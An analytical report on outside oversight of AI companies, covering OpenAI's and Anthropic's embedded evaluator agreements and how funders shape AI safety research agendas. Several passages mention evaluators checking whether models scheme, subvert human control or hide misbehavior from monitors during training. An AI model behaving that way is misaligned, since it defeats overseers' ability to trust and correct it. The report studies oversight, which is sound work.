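On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with some access to its systems and staff. It signed up four organizations whose tasks differ a good deal, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements show:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they do it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
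- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both sides hope to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027.
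- Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it finds.

Goodfire's job sounds more like a service to OpenAI than a check on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the agreements in his newsletter thezvi, thought it looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be a mistake to count it as a fourth independent audit.

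OpenAI limits assessors' access to its employees. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else at the company approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also chooses the researchers Transluce deals with and, in many cases, approves the members of the assessment team.

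Apollo has the clearest published terms on what it may say afterwards, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This improves on the summer exercise because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

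The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish from interviews. If an employee says that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest misunderstandings. It also gives the company some control over the use of evidence that insiders are best placed to provide, and a tip that can't be confirmed from documents may never reach the public.

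According to Mowshowitz, Transluce won't be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. These could be the company's most capable models, and nobody outside can test them.

OpenAI usually offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline. The company said in 2025 that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no fee but uses the company's tokens. Paying the same whatever the result removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract.

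### Altman's pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would do the same, and critics judge the November agreements by that standard.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" under such rules, she said in Boise State Public Radio's report. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked four good organizations and was glad the work was happening at all. His main complaint was that the agreements give far less access than Altman had pledged. He also objected that none of the four assessments will check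 whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is less expansive than the assessment METR had outlined. Mother Jones's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI wrote the footnote.

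OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Reuters reported in CNA that AI companies also worry that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a competitor, which is plausible because METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

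These are decent arguments for going slowly, but they don't make the November terms employee-like, because an employee doesn't work from a short list of approved colleagues. The more charitable reading is that Altman promised something before his staff had worked out how to do it, and that the pilots are a step towards it. The follow-up with Transluce and the second METR assessment will be early evidence of whether that is true.

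The assessors have their own reasons for accepting OpenAI's terms. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explained that training might be teaching models to hide misbehavior from monitors, and that a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out. Someone therefore has to examine the internal systems. An evaluator that rejected the terms could speak freely but would have much less information to report. METR also thought it useful to try out the mechanics of these assessments before anyone built a formal oversight system around them.

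Apollo Research considered the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of the deal. This seems a sensible minimum for any assessor. It doesn't give Apollo more access, but it lets readers judge how much to discount the findings.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Assessors also depend on employees willing to help them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company told AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work with an external organization that evaluates AI models.

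Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three fired researchers said in an open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from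 material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejects this account. In an October 9 statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety groups.

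The public record isn't enough to settle this. OpenAI hasn't specified what the three researchers shared, but employers often keep such details private, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. The effect on outside research depends less on who is right. OpenAI's engineers now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with evaluators, but they don't know exactly what led to the dismissals. A cautious engineer will therefore give evaluators shorter answers.

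Korbak was unimpressed by the November agreements. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni recalled that during his last week he heard auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, given what Altman had already promised.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's terms are closer to what both companies promised. On October 15, 2026, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly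 question them without revealing what they cover.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits to METR, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. The first two restrictions are easy to defend, but the third is harder because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read. Anthropic does have good commercial reasons to keep the architecture secret.

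METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow work and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. So "Anthropic allows outside evaluation" could describe an evaluator with broad freedom or one that needs the company's permission to publish.

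Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. It has a reputation to protect, but it would also lose business if its findings scared customers away from AI.

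These terms were difficult to negotiate. Earlier in the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Each company still chooses its own evaluators. METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest that any outside assessor is known to have, and it exists because Anthropic agreed to it.

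### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Social media researchers ran into the same problem several years earlier. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to work with 17 outside academics to study how its platforms affected the American presidential election. The academics took no money from the company. They published their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could raise privacy and legal objections but couldn't veto a finding.

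On paper, this arrangement is better than most corporate research agreements. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission*, which *Science* published in 2023 alongside some of the first results, he wrote that he thought the research was rigorous and the academics had been free to reach their own conclusions, but he advised against using the project as a model. Meta's employees handled the raw data and understood the company's systems far better than the academics did. The academics could ask for anything they knew about, but they had no good way to find out what else to ask for.

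A dispute over one of the experiments illustrates this. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each platform for three months around the election. Some saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources but had no detectable effect on how polarized they were. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

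Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Science* in 2024. During the experiment, Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation that the control group saw, so the study had compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Guess and colleagues replied that they had measured the algorithm as it ran at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm could produce different results.

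The reply is correct but incomplete. Nobody showed that the data were wrong or that Meta had made the changes to influence the study, and Meta had publicly acknowledged some of its emergency measures. But most readers cared about Facebook's normal algorithm, and an outsider can't easily tell when a company has stopped using it. Better access to the algorithm's history would have helped more than another promise not to interfere with the conclusions.

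AI evaluators face this risk whenever they study a live system. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring while OpenAI was expanding it, so they assessed the system as it existed on or before July 21. Fixing a date is an easy precaution, but it requires the evaluators to know that something is changing.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can avoid negotiating for access by testing products that anyone can buy. They then have to follow the same terms of service as other customers, which commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, even though safety research may require such attempts. If the company's automated systems detect an attempt, they can suspend the researcher's account before anyone asks about the purpose of the experiment.

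Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the results in *IEEE Spectrum*. Midjourney banned Southen, and also banned the new accounts he opened to continue. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook cited users' privacy and its obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order, but a commission official publicly disputed that the order required this. Academics whom Facebook had invited to study the election were still working with its data at the time.

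Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbor is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company commits not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, it also protects their accounts from suspension. The company could let a university or another trusted body approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair and independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

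Companies run access programs for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues think these are a poor substitute, partly because the company decides who gets in. Their argument also applies to embedded assessments. An evaluator working inside OpenAI can see far more than someone with an ordinary account but, unlike that person, has to stay on good terms with the company. Having both kinds of evaluator makes it easier to notice when the invited ones have become too reluctant to criticize the company.

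One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A company that receives repeated requests for help with a biological weapon can't tell from the text whether the sender is writing a paper, and waiting for an appeal may be dangerous. Approving researchers in advance deals with much of this problem but excludes some independent testers who have no university affiliation. A good safe harbor would probably give more freedom to someone testing for political bias than to someone extracting weapons instructions.

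A company's promise also has legal limits, since it doesn't bind prosecutors or the owners of other systems that a test might touch. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but research on bias or misinformation may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against giving AI research its own exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. A safe harbor that covered researchers' accounts would address that problem, but it wouldn't give them access to training records.

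### Military secrets and donated computing time

Defense agencies have even more control over access to classified information. An American researcher can't apply for a security clearance without sponsorship from a government agency or a cleared contractor. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely second-guess a decision to deny one. A cleared researcher also needs an official reason to see the particular information. Someone who wants to test a targeting system may have to meet all these requirements before seeing the sensor data on which it fails.

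A researcher who loses access to a commercial model can often buy an account or study a competitor's product, but a classified military system has no public version. The Pentagon has a testing office, which Congress created in 1983 so that the people buying weapons wouldn't be the only ones judging them. The office is still part of the department, and in 2025 the defense secretary ordered its staff cut by about half.

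The Pentagon's control over access affects only a small part of AI safety research. A university team that uses DARPA funding to study deception in a public model doesn't need classified data, and the Pentagon can't take the model away. DARPA influences that team mainly through the contract. The Pentagon has more power over a team that works on fielded weapons, because it controls the team's money, the evidence and what anyone may say about that evidence.

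Donors have much less control over access. A foundation can pay for tokens or rent computing time, and it can stop paying, but it usually has no model to withhold. Credits like those for Tinker tie a researcher to one company's service, whereas rented chips can run any open-weight model, and nobody can revoke a downloaded copy because they dislike the results.

A grant of this kind could have paid for the $400,000 of tokens used in the Hugging Face investigation and made METR and Redwood a little less dependent on OpenAI. They would still have needed OpenAI to give them the agents' records. Philanthropists can fairly easily fund computing time that a company would otherwise provide, but researchers can see a company's files or talk to its engineers only if the company agrees or a law compels it to allow this.

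## How funders choose which questions are studied

A funder can change a field by choosing which projects to pay for, even without a restrictive contract or control over access. If it favors the same kind of project for long enough, the field will end up studying different things, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result.

### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disastrous example from American medicine. In the late 1970s doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, so drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A cautious group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Others, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took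 days or weeks.

With funding from drug companies, Morganroth and researchers like him published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their quick test gradually became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

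Morganroth held the same views before the companies funded him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, so it is hard to explain the disaster as the result of companies buying opinions. The companies did use some cruder pressure, though, canceling Robert Winkle's contracts when he, another early enthusiast, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

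Holman and Bruner built a computer model to find out whether selection could mislead a field without any such pressure. In the model, 20 imaginary scientists want to know whether patients do better with or without a drug. The true success rate is 50% without the drug and 45% with it. In each round, every scientist runs trials of whichever option they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

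The scientists measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better to some than to others. The company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's benefit by more than a set margin. Its money lets them run more trials but has no other effect on them. Occasionally a newcomer replaces one of the scientists and copies the method of someone already there. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy them.

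The scientists the company favors therefore produce more of the evidence that others see and train more of the next generation. Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the group considerably less likely to settle on the right answer, and that more funding reduced the likelihood further. The company had no such influence when all the scientists used the same method, because it had nobody to favor.

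In practice, newcomers to a field have better reasons for choosing a method than how active its users are, and a funder who wants the truth might pick good methods and help them spread. But funding can spread topics as well as methods. In the heart drug case, it biased the results of a whole field. If a funder instead favors certain questions, it can bias which questions the field studies, which is called agenda bias.

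### A simplified illustration

A much cruder calculation, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the speed. It leaves out most of Holman and Bruner's model, including the evidence. Suppose half the researchers in a field use approach A and half use approach B. A funder supports everyone who uses A, which doubles the number of papers they write. Each year a random tenth of the field leaves, and the newcomers who replace them choose an approach in proportion to the papers published on each.

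Let p be the share of researchers using A. They write 2p papers for every 1 − p that the users of B write, which makes 1 + p in total, so a fraction 2p/(1 + p) of the newcomers choose A. Next year's share is

0.9p + 0.1 × 2p/(1 + p)

In the first year two-thirds of the newcomers choose A, but its share of the field rises only from 50% to 51.7%, a change too small to notice. Its share reaches about 65% after ten years and about 77% after twenty, even though no researcher has switched from B to A and the calculation doesn't assume that A is better. The shift looks larger in the literature, where A accounts for 79% of new papers by the tenth year.

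The outcome depends heavily on what a second funder does:

| Second funder's policy | Share using A after ten years |
|---|---|
| No second funder | 65% |
| Raises the output of B's users by half | 57% |
| Doubles the output of B's users | 50% |
| Rewards high output, so that A's users write three times as much as they would unfunded | 71% |

A second funder that matches the first from the beginning cancels the first funder's effect. If it arrives ten years late and matches the first funder from then on, A stays at 65%. To reverse the shift toward A, it would have to give B more support than the first funder gives A.

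The last row imitates a surprising result from the full model, to which Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funded the most productive scientists. When the agency counted company-funded trials, it gave extra money to the scientists the company favored and made the group less reliable. When it ignored those trials, the group became much more reliable. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers had also received government grants.

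AI safety groups often have several funders. This protects them less from any one funder's influence if each funder treats the others' grants, and the papers those grants paid for, as evidence that the group deserves more money.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The established researchers in the illustration never switch, and the economist Kyle Myers has good evidence that real ones are reluctant to. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) studied competitions in which the NIH set money aside for particular topics. It compared each topic with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. Scientists who apply for something far from their usual work accept the trouble of changing direction for a chance at the money, so the pattern of applications can indicate how much money it takes to get them to switch.

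A topic's similarity to scientists' previous work affected whether they applied for funding much more than the size of the budget did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers has twice estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change their research. The abstract of an early version of his paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the figure at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding, for a change of one standard deviation. He describes a change of that size as qualitatively small. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would expect about $4 million before changing their research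 by 30%, which is far more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. Both estimates are high, though they measure the change differently.

Scientists who won targeted grants published work closer to what the NIH wanted, but the effect faded after four or five years. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

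These estimates are for expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If one team in five wins a $1.5 million award from DARPA's AI Forge, applying is worth $300,000 on average. That seems unlikely to draw an established professor away from an unrelated subject, but it could easily attract someone who already works on a similar problem and is willing to adjust the proposal.

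It may take less money to persuade AI researchers to change topics than biomedical scientists, who often depend on specialized equipment and years of training in one area. Many AI researchers switched to language models within a few years, some without needing a grant. Still, Myers's results suggest that funders mostly enlarge the groups already closest to their interests. They also suggest that having an established topic partly protects a researcher's independence, and that newcomers are easier to influence because they have less to give up.

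### What the Pentagon asks for

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined what American defense agencies asked researchers to study between 2007 and 2023. They narrowed 46,175 solicitations from the federal government's grants website down to 7,187 Pentagon documents. They used software to search these, find calls that recurred from year to year and sort passages by theme, and then read a selection closely.

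The Pentagon classes the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship as basic research. In its 2024 call for the fellowship, it asked for "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but also wanted the work to relate to long-term national security needs. In an Army call for basic research at historically Black colleges and universities, the suggested uses of laser sensing included helping artillery find its targets. Researchers funded to do basic research can usually publish freely, but these calls give them less freedom to choose their questions.

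The fellowship program's neuroscience topic changed considerably over time. In 2016 it included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later years the Pentagon wanted such interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems, and wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI. A neuroscientist could have done honest work on either version of the topic.

Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring argument they call "one small problem". An agency praises a technique, notes that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix this. In a 2021 call, for example, the Pentagon praised the success of reinforcement learning at games such as chess and Go but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. An agency that reasons this way can keep finding new research to fund without asking whether it should abandon the technology.

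In 2017 and 2018, Pentagon agencies complained about the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and several of their funding calls excluded it. Their attitude had changed by about 2020. The Pentagon also tended to take up techniques soon after they became fashionable in universities, which is why Widder and colleagues write of "mutual enlistment". This makes it harder to argue that the military simply redirected academic AI.

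The study covers calls for proposals, not the projects that won funding, so a professor may have mentioned artillery in an application and then worked on general optics. Widder and colleagues present their reading as indicative rather than comprehensive, and they openly criticize American militarism. Gururaja acknowledges that the military partly funds his other work, so in his case at least, defense money did not prevent him from criticizing such funding publicly.

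### Forman and Kevles on postwar physics

Historians have debated for decades whether military funding changed the direction of American physics. After the Second World War, military agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied most of the federal money for academic physics in the United States. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that this had changed the field's direction. In his view, physicists increasingly worked on techniques and devices that suited the military, while believing they were using its money for their own purposes.

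In *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles disputed the claim that defense money distorted physics. He argued that this claim assumes physics had a true course to depart from, and he saw no good reason to believe it did. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do, and postwar physicists also helped shape the defense policies that supported them.

Military interests helped lead to the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Charles Townes had the idea in 1951, while he was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee he chaired on very short radio waves. The military wanted such waves for radar and communications, and its interest had helped draw Townes to that part of the spectrum. The maser was also excellent physics, and astronomers and clockmakers benefited from it.

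Kevles is right that nobody can say what undistorted physics would have looked like, but Forman's case doesn't really depend on knowing that. A funder biases a field's agenda if a different funder would have produced a different mix of questions, which is very plausible when one kind of funder pays for so much of the field. It is less clear that physicists lost their independence, since many of them liked the problems and some had helped to choose them.

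### Who sets the questions in AI Forge

AI Forge shows unusually clearly how a defense agency sets a research agenda. DARPA published 15 research challenges in June 2026, after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. It credits the companies, these officers and other government participants with reaching consensus on the challenges. DARPA doesn't mention any university researchers at the workshop, although universities are supposed to do the research.

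Universities can then choose among the challenges, but each may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide on the program's platform. A large computer science department must therefore choose among its professors before the program's governing council sees a proposal. The council decides who may pitch and who wins, and the winners demonstrate their results to it at the end of the year.

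Many civilian safety researchers would be happy to work on DARPA's challenges to contain AI agents that may not be trustworthy and to build models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure. Its challenge on continual learning, which means letting a system keep learning from new data while in use, is more restrictive. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks how to protect such systems from manipulation. A team could make important discoveries about those risks, but if it concluded that the military shouldn't use continual learning at all, it would be rejecting the project's premise.

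DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and they have already changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, including how to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. Continual learning no longer has its own heading. Frequent revision lets the program respond to new dangers, but the official priorities could change ten times during a five-year doctoral thesis.

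AI Forge is a fairly small program. A Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* puts its budget at $40 million, enough for about 26 awards of $1.5 million if all of it went to projects. NSF's involvement is more worrying than the size of the budget. A civilian science agency is the natural choice for the second funder in the illustration, supporting whatever the first one neglects, but it can't do this with money it spends on the same list of challenges. NSF has many other programs, so its part in AI Forge only slightly limits its ability to fill that role.

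### Philanthropic field-building

Besides choosing between existing projects, donors to AI safety have paid for career advice, fellowships, conferences and new organizations. They call this field-building. Given Myers's findings, it is a shrewd use of money, because students have no established topic to give up.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the field's central ideas to the study of human extinction and two related schools of thought, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. They also examine four ways the AI safety community forms and spreads its beliefs: online forums and career advising, forecasts of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions.

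They argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read about catastrophic risk on a forum, talk to a career adviser who takes it seriously, win a prize for an essay about it and get a job at a safety organization. Later she might recruit other students in the same way. Members also go on to work in AI companies, universities and policy organizations, where they can influence people who have never visited the forums.

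This resembles the way newcomers join the field in Holman and Bruner's model, except that the donors also pay for recruitment. But it isn't evidence that the community is wrong about AI. Any young field attracts people who think its questions are important, and its members tend to read and hire one another. Showing that people share beliefs also doesn't establish how many of them acquired those beliefs because of the money.

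The best defense of philanthropic donors is that they paid for neglected questions before others would. In 2015, when few funders had a program on making AI safe and beneficial, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects on the subject, mostly with money from Elon Musk. In 2023 NSF opened a program on the safety of systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The challenge on untrustworthy agents in DARPA's AI Forge resembles work that Redwood Research had been doing for years with philanthropic funding, though the resemblance doesn't prove that DARPA got the idea from Redwood.

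Philanthropic donors have a stronger claim to have funded some questions first than others. DARPA began a large program on explaining AI decisions in 2017, and researchers at Google and OpenAI helped write an influential list of safety problems in 2016. The donors were much closer to being the only funders of work on whether a very capable AI might deceive people or escape their control.

This defense is largely convincing for the early years, when the donors acted like a second funder that backs B by supporting people whom the rest of AI research was ignoring. They have since become the dominant funder of AI safety research outside the companies, so the same grants can make AI research as a whole more diverse while making AI safety research less so. The donors deserve credit for starting the field, but they could still be overlooking something else now.

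### Problems that help companies sell products

Companies can get useful research without asking for flattering results, by inviting outsiders to work on problems their own engineers already have. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. One suggested topic was whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, which OpenAI's researchers had just written a paper about. It was a good question, and the money encouraged outsiders to help with the company's research plan. OpenAI disbanded the team behind that plan in May 2024.

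Some safety research also improves a company's products. Researchers who worried that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals helped develop ways to train them on human judgments. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method made models better at following instructions and more pleasant to use, and it became part of ChatGPT. A study that only reveals a problem doesn't have this commercial benefit, so a company has less reason to pay for it.

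DARPA has an interest in claiming that industry neglects the problems DARPA works on because they have no commercial payoff. The claim seems wrong about some of these problems. OpenAI, for example, had strong commercial reasons to pay for better containment after the Hugging Face attack.

DARPA tells AI companies that AI Forge lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent", and offers them a chance to help shape how the government verifies future AI systems. Eight AI companies helped agree on the program's challenges, so a professor with an AI Forge award may work on a question that a company helped choose, even though the paper's acknowledgments list only government agencies.

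Companies pay people to find embarrassing flaws, including ways of tricking their models into giving dangerous answers. These are usually flaws that an engineer might be able to fix. A company has much less reason to fund research on a problem whose only remedy is to delay a release or pass a law.

### What each funder leaves out

Defense agencies are unlikely to pay for research on whether armies should use autonomous weapons at all, or whether their own AI programs are making an arms race worse. They also have little reason to fund studies of how chatbots affect children. In 2025 the Pentagon ended the Minerva Research Initiative, one of the programs that Widder and colleagues examined. Minerva had funded social science on subjects that included the international race to deploy AI. Other funders can pay for most of this work, but they can't supply classified evidence.

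The main AI safety donors leave different gaps. They have less interest in discrimination, surveillance and other harms that already happen, or in research that would be useful only if transformative AI were decades away. They are also poorly placed to fund critical research on whether catastrophic risk is exaggerated, or whether their own field-building has made matters worse by training talented people who then help AI companies build more powerful models. Other foundations fund some of this work, as they did at Gebru's institute. But AI Forge's budget is tiny compared with that of Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, so researchers may struggle to find another funder for a safety question that Coefficient Giving dismisses.

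Companies probably leave the largest gaps in what is studied. They are unlikely to pay outsiders to investigate some of the most important questions in AI safety, such as whether they released a model too early, which of them is the most careless, whether competition makes them cut corners, and whether they should stop training more powerful systems for a while. Donors do fund work on several of these questions, including possible restrictions on AI, but their money can't replace the companies' records. Researchers need a company's emails to find out why it released a model despite internal warnings, whereas they can write a good paper arguing that catastrophic risk is overrated with only a university salary and published sources.

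## Studies of Big Tech money in academic AI ethics

A funder's interests suggest which questions it would rather avoid, but finding out how many researchers accept its money, and whether they reach different conclusions when they do, requires data. The best-known attempt to collect such data for technology companies is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which examined the finances of computer science professors at four leading universities and compared the technology industry's support for academics with the tobacco industry's. Among the AI ethics professors whose funding it could establish, 58% had received money directly from a large technology company, and 97% had had some financial tie to one during their careers.

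These numbers are good evidence that company money is common in elite computer science departments, but much weaker evidence that the money has changed what professors think.

### How the Grey Hoodie study counted

Abdalla and Abdalla started with the faculty lists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They kept the 267 tenure-track professors who did research and had not retired, and searched their websites and CVs for awards or grants from a "Big Tech" company. They also checked whether the professors had received money from such a company during their doctoral or postdoctoral training, or had ever worked for one, including as interns or consultants.

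The study counted fourteen companies as Big Tech, from Google and Facebook to Samsung and OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Abdalla explained that the research team had asked researchers in their department which companies to include. He argued that a longer list would only have raised the totals. That is true, but the method also counts funding ties generously, treating a small award from Intel many years ago the same as a large current grant from Google.

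Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, and 49 met that standard. The group includes both people who have spent years on fairness and people who co-authored a single paper about it. It leaves out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who study AI ethics outside computer science departments.

### Recalculating with the missing data

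The 58% refers to 19 professors out of 33. For the other 16 ethics professors, there was too little information online to say either way. If none of those 16 had received company money, the share would be 19 out of 49, or 39%, a figure the paper also gives. If all of them had, it would be 35 out of 49, or 71%. The same calculation works for the other groups in the study:

| Professors | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible range |
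|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct company funding** | | | | | |
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| **Any financial tie** | | | | | |
| All computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

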